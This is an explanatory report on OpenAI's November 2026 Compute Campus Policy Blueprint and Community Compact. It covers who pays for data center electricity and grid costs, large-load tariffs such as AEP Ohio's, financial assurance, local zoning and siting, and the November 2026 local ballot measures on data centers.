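# OpenAI's Compute Campus Policy Blueprint: what it asks of governments that host AI data centers

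## What the blueprint is and which governments it addresses

The Compute Campus Policy Blueprint proposes federal, state and local rules for large AI data centers in the United States. OpenAI published it on November 5, 2026, alongside a second document, the National Community Compact. "Compute campus" is OpenAI's name for a large AI data center site together with its power and cooling equipment. The blueprint covers who pays for the electricity these sites use and for the grid equipment that serves them, as well as water, noise, public disclosure, tax breaks and local jobs. Its proposals become binding only if a legislature, a regulator or a local government adopts them.

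### Two documents with different reach

OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, which announced both documents, separates the company's commitments from its policy proposals. The commitments are voluntary and appear in the Compact. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026), OpenAI will pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it both owns and operates. For each of these campuses, it will publish a "local compact" of site-specific promises, involve residents while the plans can still change, name a local contact, and report on progress every year. Before major spending begins, it will provide collateral or a guarantee to cover grid costs if it delays, shrinks or cancels the project.

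The blueprint asks public authorities to put duties on every developer. Much of it would turn promises OpenAI makes in its Compact into general rules. For example, OpenAI promises financial assurance for its own campuses, and the blueprint asks state regulators to require similar protection from all large electricity customers. The blueprint would also limit the industry's use of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which some developers use to stop public officials from discussing a project. Sataua (2026), in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, reports that OpenAI will no longer make officials sign an NDA as a condition of talks, though it keeps narrow protections for security and trade secrets.

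OpenAI says it wants rules because voluntary commitments need the support of federal, state and local law, EconoTimes reported. It plausibly has a commercial reason too, since a common rule would remove the cost advantage of rivals that leave part of the bill for their substations to the utility's other customers. Some of OpenAI's largest competitors would have little to fear from such a rule. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, notes that Anthropic promised in February to cover electricity costs, and that Google did so for a planned $17 billion data center in Wyoming on the day the blueprint appeared. A smaller developer with weaker credit might find the collateral much harder to provide.

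Other parts of the blueprint ask for measures that no company could promise, such as faster upgrades to long-distance power lines and more generous federal tax incentives for clean electricity. These measures would help developers as well as constrain them, so only part of the document is self-restraint.

### How large a compute campus is

A gigawatt is one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts. In an earlier infrastructure paper, OpenAI (2025) described one gigawatt as roughly enough to power a small American city and put total US generating capacity at 1,251 gigawatts. The city comparison may understate the amount, since a campus that drew a full gigawatt around the clock would use about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, as much as about 800,000 average American homes.

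Single projects now exceed that size. Collins (2026), in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*, describes a planned OpenAI campus in Georgia of 3.2 gigawatts, about a quarter of one percent of all US generating capacity. The campus would be larger than all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which was 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023. The property news outlet Bisnow reported those totals, which came from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar.

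A campus with this much demand is a "large-load customer", an electricity user so big that it needs special terms or new grid equipment. The utility may have to build substations, high-voltage lines and even power plants to serve the campus, and it has to start paying for them years before the campus pays its first full bill.

### How a utility recovers its costs

Most Americans buy electricity, or at least its delivery, from a regulated utility: a company with a local monopoly whose prices a state body must approve. The name of that body varies (Public Service Commission, Public Utilities Commission), and "state utility commission" covers them all. The commission first works out how much money the utility may collect in a year:

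annual revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the utility's equipment, minus the part customers have already paid off through depreciation. The commission then divides the total among customer classes, such as households and factories, and sets prices for each. Customers who pay these regulated prices are called ratepayers.

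Suppose a utility spends $400 million on lines and substations for one campus, pays the equipment off evenly over 40 years and is allowed to earn 7% a year on the unpaid balance. Leaving aside taxes and running costs, the first year's charge is $38 million, made up of $10 million in depreciation and $28 million in return. If the campus closes after five years, the unpaid balance is $350 million and the sixth year's charge is $34.5 million. If the commission lets the utility spread that charge over a million households, each pays $34.50 that year for equipment built for the campus. This is a stranded cost, money spent on equipment that the intended customer no longer pays for. The commission can instead make the utility's shareholders absorb some of the loss, for instance if it finds that the investment was imprudent. If the developer had posted collateral as financial assurance, the utility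 would draw on that first.

Commissions can also approve a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms that applies only to very large customers and separates their costs from everyone else's. Even if the tariff allocates the cost of wires and substations perfectly, a campus can still raise household bills where utilities buy power on a wholesale market, because a big new buyer can push up the price for all of them until new supply arrives.

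### Which government decides what

No single American government controls a data center project. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates wholesale power sales and the use of interstate transmission lines, although most of Texas has a separate grid that falls largely outside its authority. States regulate the prices that homes and businesses pay, and they approve most power plants and the routes of most new lines. City-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives, which serve about a quarter of US customers, mostly set their own prices through a city council or an elected board. A state can also restrict data centers directly, as Texas did in August 2026 when Governor Greg Abbott paused new grid connections for them (Gioino, 2026, *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*).

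Land use is mainly a local matter. States delegate zoning to counties, cities and townships, which can refuse a site or attach conditions to a permit. Localities can also ban data centers above a certain size, as voters in Sunbury, Ohio, did in November. Local ordinances usually govern noise as well. Authority over water is more divided. State law determines who may draw from a river or an aquifer, a local utility often sells treated water, and federal law sets the framework for wastewater discharge permits.

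All three levels of government can grant tax breaks. Congress writes the tax credits for power plants, and state legislatures decide whether servers are exempt from sales tax. Counties, cities and sometimes school districts give up property tax, within limits that state law sets.

The table matches the blueprint's reported proposals to these powers. According to EconoTimes, the financial assurance proposal is meant for state utility commissions, and the proposals on transmission and clean-electricity incentives are meant for Congress. EconoTimes doesn't name a recipient for the others, so the middle column lists the bodies that hold the relevant power.

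| Proposal | Who would have to act | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cover their own electricity costs | State utility commissions, or state legislatures directing them; councils and boards of city-owned and cooperative utilities | Deutscher |
| Large-load customers provide financial assurance | State utility commissions | EconoTimes |
| Easier grid connections for campuses that can safely cut demand when power is scarce | Utilities and grid operators, under state or federal regulators | EconoTimes |
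| Incentives to use less power at times of peak stress | Utilities, with approval from state utility commissions | Deutscher |
| Faster transmission upgrades | Congress | EconoTimes |
| Restored and expanded tax incentives for clean electricity | Congress | EconoTimes |
| Limits on NDAs with public officials | State legislatures; counties and cities for their own officials | EconoTimes, Deutscher |
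| Public reporting on water, energy, noise and hiring | State legislatures; counties and cities through permit conditions | EconoTimes |
| Public terms, measurable commitments and clawbacks (ways to recover a tax break from a developer that falls short) | State legislatures; counties and cities that grant tax breaks | EconoTimes |
| Early notice of purchasing plans for local suppliers | Developers; a state or city could make it a condition of a tax break | EconoTimes |
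| Use of hiring forecasts to help train residents | Employers, with public training providers | EconoTimes |

States appear in most of these rows and Congress in only two. Even if Congress did everything OpenAI asks, dozens of separate legislatures and commissions would still set the rules on household bills, secrecy and tax breaks, and a developer could face strict terms in one state and loose ones in a neighboring state.

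### From the January pledge to the blueprint

OpenAI made its promises about electricity before it published either document. In January 2025 the company announced Stargate, its program to build AI infrastructure in the United States, with a target of 10 gigawatts by 2029. A year later, OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) promised a locally tailored plan for every Stargate site and committed the company to "paying our own way on energy", so that its operations would not raise other people's electricity prices. Depending on the site, that could mean funding new power plants and grid upgrades, or cutting the campus's power use when the grid is under strain.

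The pledge gave three examples, and the arrangements differ a good deal:

- In Wisconsin, the developers Oracle and Vantage were working with the utility WEC Energy on a dedicated electricity rate, under which the developers would underwrite all of the investment in power infrastructure. This is a large-load tariff in all but name. It was still a proposal when OpenAI cited it.
- In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy would serve a campus from its existing power supply, with a new battery that the project would pay for.
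- In Milam County, Texas, the developer SB Energy planned to build and fund enough generation and storage to supply most of the campus's power.

In all three cases, a partner of OpenAI's was to pay for or build the equipment, and in two of them a utility had to agree to the terms. OpenAI therefore relied on other parties to meet its goal of "paying our own way", under arrangements that ranged from a special tariff to a private power supply. The pledge did not end local opposition. A photograph with Sataua's article shows demonstrators protesting against the Michigan project in Saline at the end of July.

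More specific commitments in Georgia and Ohio followed. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI described the November documents as the next step after discussions with residents, local leaders, schools and businesses. The Compact goes further than the January text, which contained no general promise of collateral against cancellation and did not mention noise studies or NDAs. The January text also contained no requests to lawmakers.

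Two earlier OpenAI papers also made requests of government, but they focused on building more infrastructure quickly. In November 2024, OpenAI proposed "AI Economic Zones", in which states would speed up permits for data centers and power plants, and suggested reserving some of the computing power for local use in return, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The 2025 infrastructure paper based its case on competition with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in a single year. The 2026 blueprint keeps some of that agenda in its requests to Congress and adds obligations for developers. This suggests that OpenAI had come to see public consent, as well as permits and power, as a constraint on construction.

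### The election and the timing

OpenAI released the documents on a Thursday, two days after Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections. ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026) reported a Senate count of 54 seats to 44 that morning. Democrats had campaigned for curbs on data center construction, as Deutscher notes, and local voters had opposed data centers in nearly every ballot measure about them.

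Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*, reports OpenAI's claim that it was preparing the pledges before the election. The company also told Gioino that the Compact had been in preparation for months and put in writing what OpenAI was already promising at its campuses. The record supports this timeline at least in part, since the central promise on electricity dates from January, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*, reported the new name on November 2, the day before the polls opened.

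Yet the company also tied the release to the election result. Sataua quotes a LinkedIn post in which Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that voters had made their concerns clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action". The two accounts can both be true, since OpenAI could have spent months on the document and still chosen its publication date with the election in mind. The Texas pause shows that opposition was visible well before November.

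The change in Congress mainly affects the prospects of the blueprint's two federal requests. Republicans cut back the clean-electricity tax credits in 2025, so a Democratic majority is more likely to be receptive to restoring them, but a bill would still need a Republican president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

### The dispute over the name

OpenAI had already used the terms "Stargate campuses" and "AI campuses" in January. According to Sataua's account of the blueprint, OpenAI argues that "compute campus" captures an economic role that extends beyond the buildings. OpenAI's reasoning is that specialized equipment and regular hardware upgrades create lasting demand for skilled workers and local suppliers, much as a large factory does.

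Allen Adamson, a brand strategist whom Sataua interviewed for Fortune, doubts that the name will help. He compared it with Facebook's change of name to Meta, which in his view was partly an attempt to leave public anger at social media behind and did not change the company's business. "A campus implies a university, not a warehouse," he said, and residents may expect a place where people do AI research but get buildings full of servers and power equipment. He also thinks a new name works best after a product has improved, because people then have a reason to look at it again. By that test OpenAI has moved early, since the promises it published with the name apply to future campuses and neighbors cannot yet inspect the results.

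Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Fortune that the term "compute campus" might confuse residents at first. He said that once they understood what a developer was building, they would still see "a big ugly thing in my neighborhood" that used water and raised their energy costs. His objection does not address OpenAI's economic argument, because a site that residents dislike can still employ people. Whether the name is fair depends largely on how many skilled jobs and local contracts remain after construction ends.

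## Choosing sites and giving residents a say

Most large data centers need a zoning decision from a county, city or township. The hearing before that decision is usually residents' first formal chance to object, and it tends to come late. Allison Clements, a former member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, says in her introduction to a podcast episode in Heatmap's *Transcript* (2026) that many communities first hear of a project after the big choices about its location, power supply and tax abatement have been made. OpenAI offers to start the conversation sooner, but the benefit to residents depends on what the developer can still change at that point.

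### How a site wins approval

The order varies by state and the stages overlap, but a typical project goes like this:

1. The developer finds a large parcel near high-voltage lines and buys an option on it, an exclusive right to purchase the land at an agreed price within a set time. Options cost little compared with the land, so a developer can hold several and drop the sites that disappoint. This stage involves no public hearing.
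2. The developer asks the utility whether the grid can supply the site, and the utility studies what new equipment it would need. Meanwhile the developer sounds out local officials about water, roads and tax breaks, sometimes under an NDA.
3. If the zoning doesn't already permit a data center, the developer applies for a rezoning or a special permit. A planning commission usually reviews the application, the local government holds a public hearing, and an elected council or an appointed board votes.
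4. The developer signs a binding agreement with the utility, completes the land purchase and obtains the remaining permits, such as an air permit for backup generators.
5. Construction begins, often in phases that last several years.

How much power officials and residents have at the third stage depends on which kind of approval the developer needs. A rezoning changes the local law for a piece of land. Elected officials have wide discretion to refuse one, and in some states residents can petition for a referendum on a rezoning that the council has approved. A special permit, which many places call a conditional use permit, applies an existing law that allows data centers if they meet certain conditions. A board that turns down a developer who meets all of them risks losing in court. Where the zoning allows data centers outright, officials only check the plans against the code, and residents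 may not get a hearing.

The law also protects developers if a locality later changes its rules. In most states, a developer that holds a valid permit and has spent heavily in reliance on it gains a "vested right" to finish, even if the locality then bans data centers. Some states lock in the rules earlier, when the developer files its application. So the legal deadline for residents to contest a site is usually the zoning vote, plus a short period for appeals or a referendum petition. The practical deadline comes sooner, around the time the developer commits to one parcel and one grid connection, because changing either means new studies and months of delay. After that, residents might still win a wider tree buffer or a lower noise limit, but they are unlikely to get the project moved.

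A local government that rejects a data center early may still be unable to stop it. Saline Township, Michigan, hosts a campus that the developer Related Digital is building for Oracle and OpenAI. The township voted 4 to 1 against the project and was then sued over "exclusionary zoning", according to the *Data Center Opposition Playbook* (2026), an anonymous campaign site. Construction went ahead. Michigan law forbids zoning decisions that totally exclude a land use for which there is a demonstrated need, so a township that rejects its only data center proposal may not be able to defend that decision in court.

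### What OpenAI offers at each stage

OpenAI promises in the Compact to involve residents while plans can still change, publish a local compact for each campus and name a lasting local contact. Sataua adds that the company will publish its construction plans. OpenAI writes in its announcement that host communities "should have a clear say", and a spokesperson told Sataua that the company wants communities to have "a say in how they're built". The spokesperson's wording is about how OpenAI builds, and the press accounts of the Compact report no commitment to leave if residents don't want it to build there.

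In the local compact process, residents say what they want and their answers go into a public document. In Pike County, Ohio, for example, families told OpenAI that childcare was a priority. But OpenAI announced that it was joining the Ohio project before a compact existed there, and said it would keep meeting residents to shape one as the work moved forward. The developer, SB Energy, already had the site, part of which is federal land at a former uranium enrichment plant. Residents could influence the benefits and perhaps the operating rules, but not the location.

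"While plans can still change" requires more than that, if OpenAI means it to cover location. The company would have to talk to residents during the first or second stage, when developers have a commercial reason to keep quiet, because a landowner who learns that OpenAI wants the parcel will ask for more money. One solution is to buy options on two or three sites in private, then announce all of them before signing with a utility. The landowners' prices would already be fixed, and residents would have real alternatives to discuss. OpenAI would bear the cost of the options it let lapse, which is small compared with the cost of a campus.

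The local contact is useful because construction traffic and equipment noise start long after the hearing, when the officials who approved the project may have left office. A contact with the authority to stop night work or order a repair would solve these problems instead of just recording them, as a complaints line would.

Better consultation may also fail to address what many opponents object to. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) draws on interviews with officials, water utility staff and community advocates in several states. Several of them had noticed that, over the previous six to twelve months, opposition had shifted from specific complaints, such as noise or the distance to the nearest house, toward objections to data centers in general. A developer can address specific complaints by redesigning the site but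 has little to offer someone who objects to the industry. OpenAI's Chris Lehane seems to recognize this difficulty. Sataua reports that he acknowledged after the election that data centers had become a proxy for worries about affordability, corporate power and loss of local control.

### Whether the blueprint contains a siting rule

Any siting rule for the whole industry would have to come from the blueprint, but EconoTimes, Deutscher and Sataua don't report one. They mention no zoning standard, minimum distance from homes (a "setback"), preference for old industrial land or local veto. Their articles are short summaries of a longer document, so the blueprint may contain a siting rule that they left out. The reported proposal closest to siting is the limit on NDAs, which would let officials talk about a project during the second stage, before anyone has voted.

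If the full text does leave siting alone, local governments would keep the powers that state law gives them now, which vary widely. Some places have detailed rules for data centers, while others have no zoning. In Adams County, Ohio, voters approved two measures in November that created zoning for unincorporated areas, so a data center there now needs land zoned for a compatible use. Without zoning, there is no rezoning hearing, and residents may have only a developer's voluntary promise to consult them.

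### Earlier requests for faster permits

OpenAI's earlier infrastructure proposals barely mentioned residents. OpenAI (2024) proposed AI Economic Zones that state and federal governments would create together, with incentives for states to approve data centers, solar and wind farms, and restarted nuclear reactors faster. The computing power that developers reserved in return for subsidies could go to public universities; OpenAI's example was a hub in Kansas for AI in farming. Counties and cities had no role in creating the zones. The paper described local people as future workers whose training the government could fund.

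The proposal did not include overriding local zoning, but it could have had a similar effect. Counties get their zoning power from the state, so a state that wanted the federal incentives could have set deadlines for county decisions or taken some decisions away from counties.

OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) backed the SPEED Act, a bipartisan bill to shorten federal environmental reviews, and suggested using AI to help carry them out. These reviews apply to a private data center only when a federal agency has to make a decision about it, such as whether to lease land or issue a wetlands permit, so the bill would have little effect on a county's rezoning vote. OpenAI argued that authoritarian governments can build by fiat, and that democracies had to show they could build as fast "without sacrificing transparency, reliability, or accountability".

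In its 2025 paper, OpenAI addressed consent by arguing that free societies build infrastructure because people want or need it, and cited ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users as evidence of demand. But those users are spread across the world, while at most a few thousand people live beside a campus. Wide demand for AI doesn't show whether those neighbors agree to host one. The Compact, published 14 months later, is an attempt to deal with the neighbors directly, which is a real change of approach.

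Daniel Goetzel wrote for the Harvard Kennedy School that under OpenAI's earlier model, the company would get faster permits, fast-track approval to build and financial incentives. Local governments would get many construction jobs and a low to moderate number of permanent ones. He expected governors, mayors and county executives to enter high-stakes negotiations with OpenAI and its competitors and thought they needed a playbook, but many voters have since decided against negotiating.

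### What voters decided in November

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, and the side that favored limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) reports the results in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, written for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. They rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The side that favored limits lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of certain developments.

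Three cases show how differently these measures work:

- Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for large developments. The thresholds are 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of power and half a million gallons of water a day, and a project that exceeds any one of them needs a vote. OpenAI's planned Georgia campus would exceed the electricity limit 160 times over.
- In Wilmington, Ohio, voters rejected four rezonings from residential to industrial use. They acted at the third stage of the approval process and stopped data centers on those sites without banning them anywhere else.
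- In Janesville, Wisconsin, the measure covers one piece of city-owned land, a former General Motors plant. Any project there that costs more than $450 million now needs voter approval. Ballotpedia News reports that the developer Viridian Partners had proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus of 11 buildings. If voters reject a plan, any new plan for the site needs another referendum.

Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a milder condition, similar to OpenAI's ideas about financial assurance. It requires developers of very large data centers to give the community a financial guarantee if they want certain tax incentives.

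The 40-to-1 result represents less of the country than it suggests. By the count in Bonatesta's breakdown, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and nine were non-binding. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where a project has already angered people. Still, the results fit broader polling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* cites a national poll in which 70% of Americans opposed a data center nearby, a higher share than opposed gas plants, wind farms or nuclear facilities. Voters also defeated seven advisory measures that asked them to express support for data centers, even though approval would have had no legal effect.

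OpenAI had an early warning of local opposition. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, a city of about 12,000 people, held what was apparently the country's first municipal anti-data center referendum (Katzenberger, 2026). OpenAI had named the city as a Stargate site three months before the vote. The lobbying firm MultiState reports that residents approved a rule requiring voter approval for tax incentives. The rule gives residents a vote on subsidies but leaves zoning decisions with the council.

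More votes are due in December. Clarksville, Arkansas, decides on bonds for two data center projects, and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban.

### Moratoria

A moratorium is a temporary halt on new projects, usually to give a government time to write rules. Three Maine communities approved six-month moratoria on November 3, after Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide one. MultiState sees the veto as one reason opponents elsewhere turned to local ballots. In Ohio, campaigners were seeking a statewide vote on banning data centers that need 25 megawatts or more. MultiState said in May that such a ban could be a model for the 23 states where citizens can put measures on the ballot.

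Texas has gone furthest among the large states, with its August pause on new grid connections. Governor Greg Abbott said that month that data center companies "dug their own grave". Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques (2026), in *Leaders Pivoting on Data Centers Require More Than Roads, Water, and Power*, note that nine months earlier he had joined Google executives to announce a $40 billion investment and called Texas the epicenter of AI development. The pause may continue after Abbott leaves office, since Fortune reports that the governor-elect campaigned on a data center freeze.

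A six-month moratorium is short compared with the time it takes to plan a campus. A developer can extend its land option, continue the utility study and apply when the moratorium ends, and a project with vested rights may be able to proceed during it. A moratorium gives local governments time to draft rules, which many of them need. The Federation of American Scientists found that development had outpaced most local governments' capacity to respond. A county that doesn't write an ordinance in those six months will face the same application under the same rules.

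### Rival advice for local governments

A county writing its own rules can find detailed guidance from groups with very different aims. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says the purpose of its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) is to stop "rampant" expansion. The toolkit puts prohibition first among the local measures, followed by moratoria and rejecting projects that don't fit a locality's goals. But it has eight pages on conditional use permits, six on zoning amendments and only one on moratoria, so a county that would accept a data center on strict terms could use much of it. Local Progress, a network of progressive officials, calls the construction boom a corporate power grab. Its *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026) also offers local governments ways to stop, slow and restrict data centers.

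Third Way, a center-left think tank, prefers that communities bargain with developers. Its paper *No Free Ride* uses Quincy, Washington, as the main example. Quincy used data center tax revenue to lower residents' property taxes, replace a hospital and upgrade the high school. The paper also points to communities that require a benefits agreement before a project can proceed. In this kind of contract, the developer promises particular things, such as money for a fire station, usually in exchange for local support or approval.

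Community benefits agreements are the established method closest to OpenAI's local compacts. AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that they "pale in comparison to legislation" because each covers only one project. It also warns that the way the parties negotiate matters as much as the terms. The record so far supports that warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* reports that many negotiations take place in private, which gives residents far fewer chances to influence the terms. The group had to file public records requests to obtain some of the contracts.

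The officials the Federation of American Scientists interviewed for its guide took a middle position, which is the most convincing of the three. They said a benefits agreement should supplement a zoning ordinance, because the agreement can't fix a gap in the zoning and the ordinance can't include promises specific to one project. By the same logic, a local compact could add to a county's rules but would be a poor substitute for them. A county that accepted OpenAI's local compact without writing an ordinance would have no ordinance to apply to the next developer.

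### Whether a locality should be able to refuse

None of this guidance settles how much power residents should have. One argument for a local veto is that it gives them bargaining power. A developer that can build regardless has little reason to offer more than it must, and OpenAI's record is consistent with this. Its 2024 and 2025 papers, written before the wave of local votes, offered host communities little besides training. A veto also makes sense when a decision is hard to reverse and one side knows far more than the other. Several people interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists guide could not name a data center that had shut down or been formally decommissioned, so nobody knows how well the usual promises to clear a site will work. A small county has good reason to refuse that risk until other places have taken it.

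However, a veto in every locality could amount to a national ban that no legislature had passed. If 70% of Americans oppose a data center nearby, most places that held a vote would refuse. Demand would continue. World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* includes a projection that US data center capacity could more than triple to 194 gigawatts by 2035. Some of that construction would move to places that have no zoning or too little money to turn down the taxes. A town that refused would lose the kind of tax revenue that paid for Quincy's hospital, and a landowner who wanted to sell would lose the sale.

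A town that vetoes a campus may still face the higher electricity prices it feared if the campus goes to the next county and both places buy power on the same wholesale market. A veto protects residents well against noise, traffic and the loss of farmland, which stay close to the site, but it does little about grid costs, which need state or federal rules.

The timing of a vote matters as much as the right to hold one. Janesville's rule lets voters reject a plan, but every later plan then needs its own referendum, and a developer could spend years on designs without learning what residents would accept. A county could instead publish its conditions in advance, keep the discretion to refuse, and hold the vote before the developer signs with the utility. Residents would then decide while another site was still a realistic choice, and a developer who lost would have spent money only on a land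 option and some studies. OpenAI could support this arrangement without contradicting its stated principles, because its promise to consult people while plans can still change implies a decision at about that point.

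## Making large electricity users pay the costs they cause

A county can refuse a campus, but in most places the state utility commission decides what the campus pays for electricity. According to Deutscher and EconoTimes, the blueprint's central requests are that developers cover their own electricity costs and that large customers provide financial assurance. This assurance would pay for a campus's equipment if the campus failed.

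Few politicians object to the principle. In September the House of Representatives passed a bill with a similar aim by 417 votes to 3, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026). It is harder to work out which costs a campus causes and whether a state commission has the power to add them to the campus's electricity bill.

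### Which costs a commission can assign

Regulators start from the principle of cost causation. Tech Policy Press' *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* describes the usual rule, under which a customer pays for costs that would not exist without it and all customers share the cost of whatever benefits the wider system. The rule is more helpful for some kinds of cost than for others.

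It works well for the direct connection, meaning the substation at the campus and the line that joins it to the grid. Nobody else needs this equipment, so a commission can assign its full cost to the campus and make the developer pay before construction. The utility then has no investment to recover from other customers if the campus closes. Utilities may dislike this arrangement because they earn a return only on money they invest themselves.

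The cost of shared transmission is harder to assign. A high-voltage line built for a campus may also relieve congestion for a nearby city, so engineers can disagree about who needed it. Because federal regulators set most of the charges for these lines, a state commission mainly decides how to divide its state's share among customer classes. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and wholesale market in all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, spreads the cost of some large lines across many utilities. A line needed for data centers in one state can therefore raise bills in another, whose commission has no authority over those data centers.

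How regulators can charge large users for new power plants depends on who owns the plants. In many states the utility owns them and the commission approves their cost, so the commission can put the cost of a new plant into a separate rate for the customers that need it. The dedicated rate planned in Wisconsin would do this for new solar, battery storage and other capacity, according to TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026).

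Without a separate rate, a campus can pay the same price as everyone else and still raise other customers' bills. Suppose a utility sells 9 billion kilowatt-hours a year from old plants at 5 cents each, and a campus needs another billion, which new plants supply at 8 cents. The average cost, which every customer pays, rises to 5.3 cents. The campus pays $53 million for power that cost $80 million to produce, and the other customers pay the remaining $27 million.

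A state tariff can't make a large user cover the increase it causes in other customers' wholesale capacity costs. PJM pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand, and it sets the price at an auction, normally about three years ahead. Every buyer pays the same price per megawatt. Suppose existing customers need 1,000 megawatts and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, so they pay $100,000 a day. A new campus then needs 50 megawatts, and PJM has to accept more expensive plants, which raises the price to $150. The campus pays $7,500 a day, which is its full share, but the existing customers now pay $150,000. The extra $50,000 doesn't correspond to any charge on the campus's utility bill, so a state commission has nothing to reassign.

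### What a large-load tariff contains

Large-load tariffs mainly cover the cost of the wires and, where the utility owns them, the power plants. They have spread quickly. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes them as one of several measures that also weed out speculative projects. A developer that plans to build only one data center is less likely to request power from several utilities if each request commits it to years of payments.

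One of the best-known examples is the data center tariff of AEP Ohio, a utility. On July 9, 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered the company to create it (PUCO, 2025). The commission adopted a settlement that AEP Ohio had reached with the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others, and rejected a competing settlement. The table gives the main terms as reported by the law firm Vorys and by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry.

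| Part of the tariff | Purpose | AEP Ohio's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Separate customer class | Keeps the special terms, and the costs behind them, apart from other customers | New data center load above 25 megawatts, including expansions |
| Minimum charge | Recovers grid costs from a campus that uses less power than it reserved | Up to 85% of the contracted capacity each month, against 65% before |
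| Contract length | Keeps the customer paying while the utility recovers its investment | Up to four years to reach full demand, then at least eight more |
| Collateral | Gives the utility something to draw on if the customer can't pay | Higher requirements for customers without strong credit ratings and large cash reserves |
| Exit fee | Puts a price on leaving early | Three years of minimum charges |

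The new terms make data centers pay the costs they cause mainly through the minimum charge. A data center that reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 50 pays as if it used 85, up from 65 under the old terms. AEP, the utility's parent company, describes this as paying for 85% of the energy a customer signs up for, but EPRI's term, "billing demand", is more accurate. Energy is the amount of electricity a customer uses over a month, while demand is the highest rate at which it draws power, which determines how large the wires must be. AEP Ohio delivers power but doesn't own the plants that produce it, so its minimum charge protects other customers from paying for idle wires. The charge doesn't change the capacity auction in PJM, where AEP Ohio's customers are.

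AEP says a sliding scale gives small and mid-sized data centers more flexibility. This makes sense because losing one would leave much less equipment unused than losing a large one.

The Ohio class covers only data centers. The blueprint's request, as EconoTimes describes it, covers large electricity customers in general, which is easier to defend. A steel mill that reserves 300 megawatts and then closes leaves a substation idle, just as a data center would. The Center for Data Innovation makes this argument about the House bill, whose threshold is 100 megawatts. A state might still start with data centers because most of the sudden growth comes from them. PNNL, a federal laboratory that reviewed state laws and utility rate cases on the subject, reports that data center demand has tripled over the past decade.

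### Who stands behind the contract

A long contract is worth only as much as the company that signs it. Developers often put each project in a separate subsidiary that owns the site and little else. If the project fails, the utility may win a claim against a company with no money. This is the reason for financial assurance, which can take several forms:

- A parent company's guarantee costs little to provide, but it loses its value if the parent gets into trouble too.
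- A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay the utility if the customer doesn't. The developer pays the bank a yearly fee, which rises with the risk.
- Cash is the safest form for the utility and the most expensive for the developer, which could have spent the money on servers.

According to Vorys, Ohio exempts a data center from the increased collateral requirement if it has ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and holds more than ten times the required amount in cash or its equivalent. The exemption saves money for companies that are very likely to pay. But a credit rating describes a company's current finances, and the contract can last 12 years. A commission that adopts the blueprint's idea should require an exempt customer to post collateral as soon as its rating falls, while it can still get a letter of credit.

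OpenAI's promise to provide financial assurance before major spending begins is useful because the utility takes on risk when it orders transformers, well before the campus uses any power. If a tariff collected collateral only when service began, other customers would be unprotected during construction, when many projects change.

### A cancellation, worked through

The following case is illustrative. A utility spends $500 million on equipment for one campus and plans to recover the money evenly over 20 years, or $25 million a year. The example ignores financing costs, which would make the real sums higher. The campus closes after four years, when it has paid $100 million:

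stranded cost = $500 million − (4 × $25 million) = $400 million

If the utility has a million other customers and the commission lets it charge them for the whole amount, each pays $400, or $25 a year over the remaining 16 years. If the developer had posted $300 million in collateral, the utility would draw on it first. The remaining $100 million would cost each customer $100, or $6.25 a year.

Terms like Ohio's would protect these customers less than the 85% figure suggests. If the minimum charge recovers 85% of the yearly $25 million, or $21.25 million, an exit fee of three years' charges would bring in about $64 million, and each customer would owe $336. If the utility could instead hold the campus to the remaining eight years of a 12-year contract, it would collect $170 million, and each customer would owe $230. Even if the campus paid the full $25 million a year for all 12 years and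 then left, it would have covered only $300 million of the $500 million.

The gap exists because the contract ends before the utility recovers its money. A commission could close it by lengthening the contract, charging the campus more in the early years, or requiring collateral equal to the unpaid balance. Collateral suits this problem well because the required amount would start high and fall by $25 million a year as the campus paid down its equipment.

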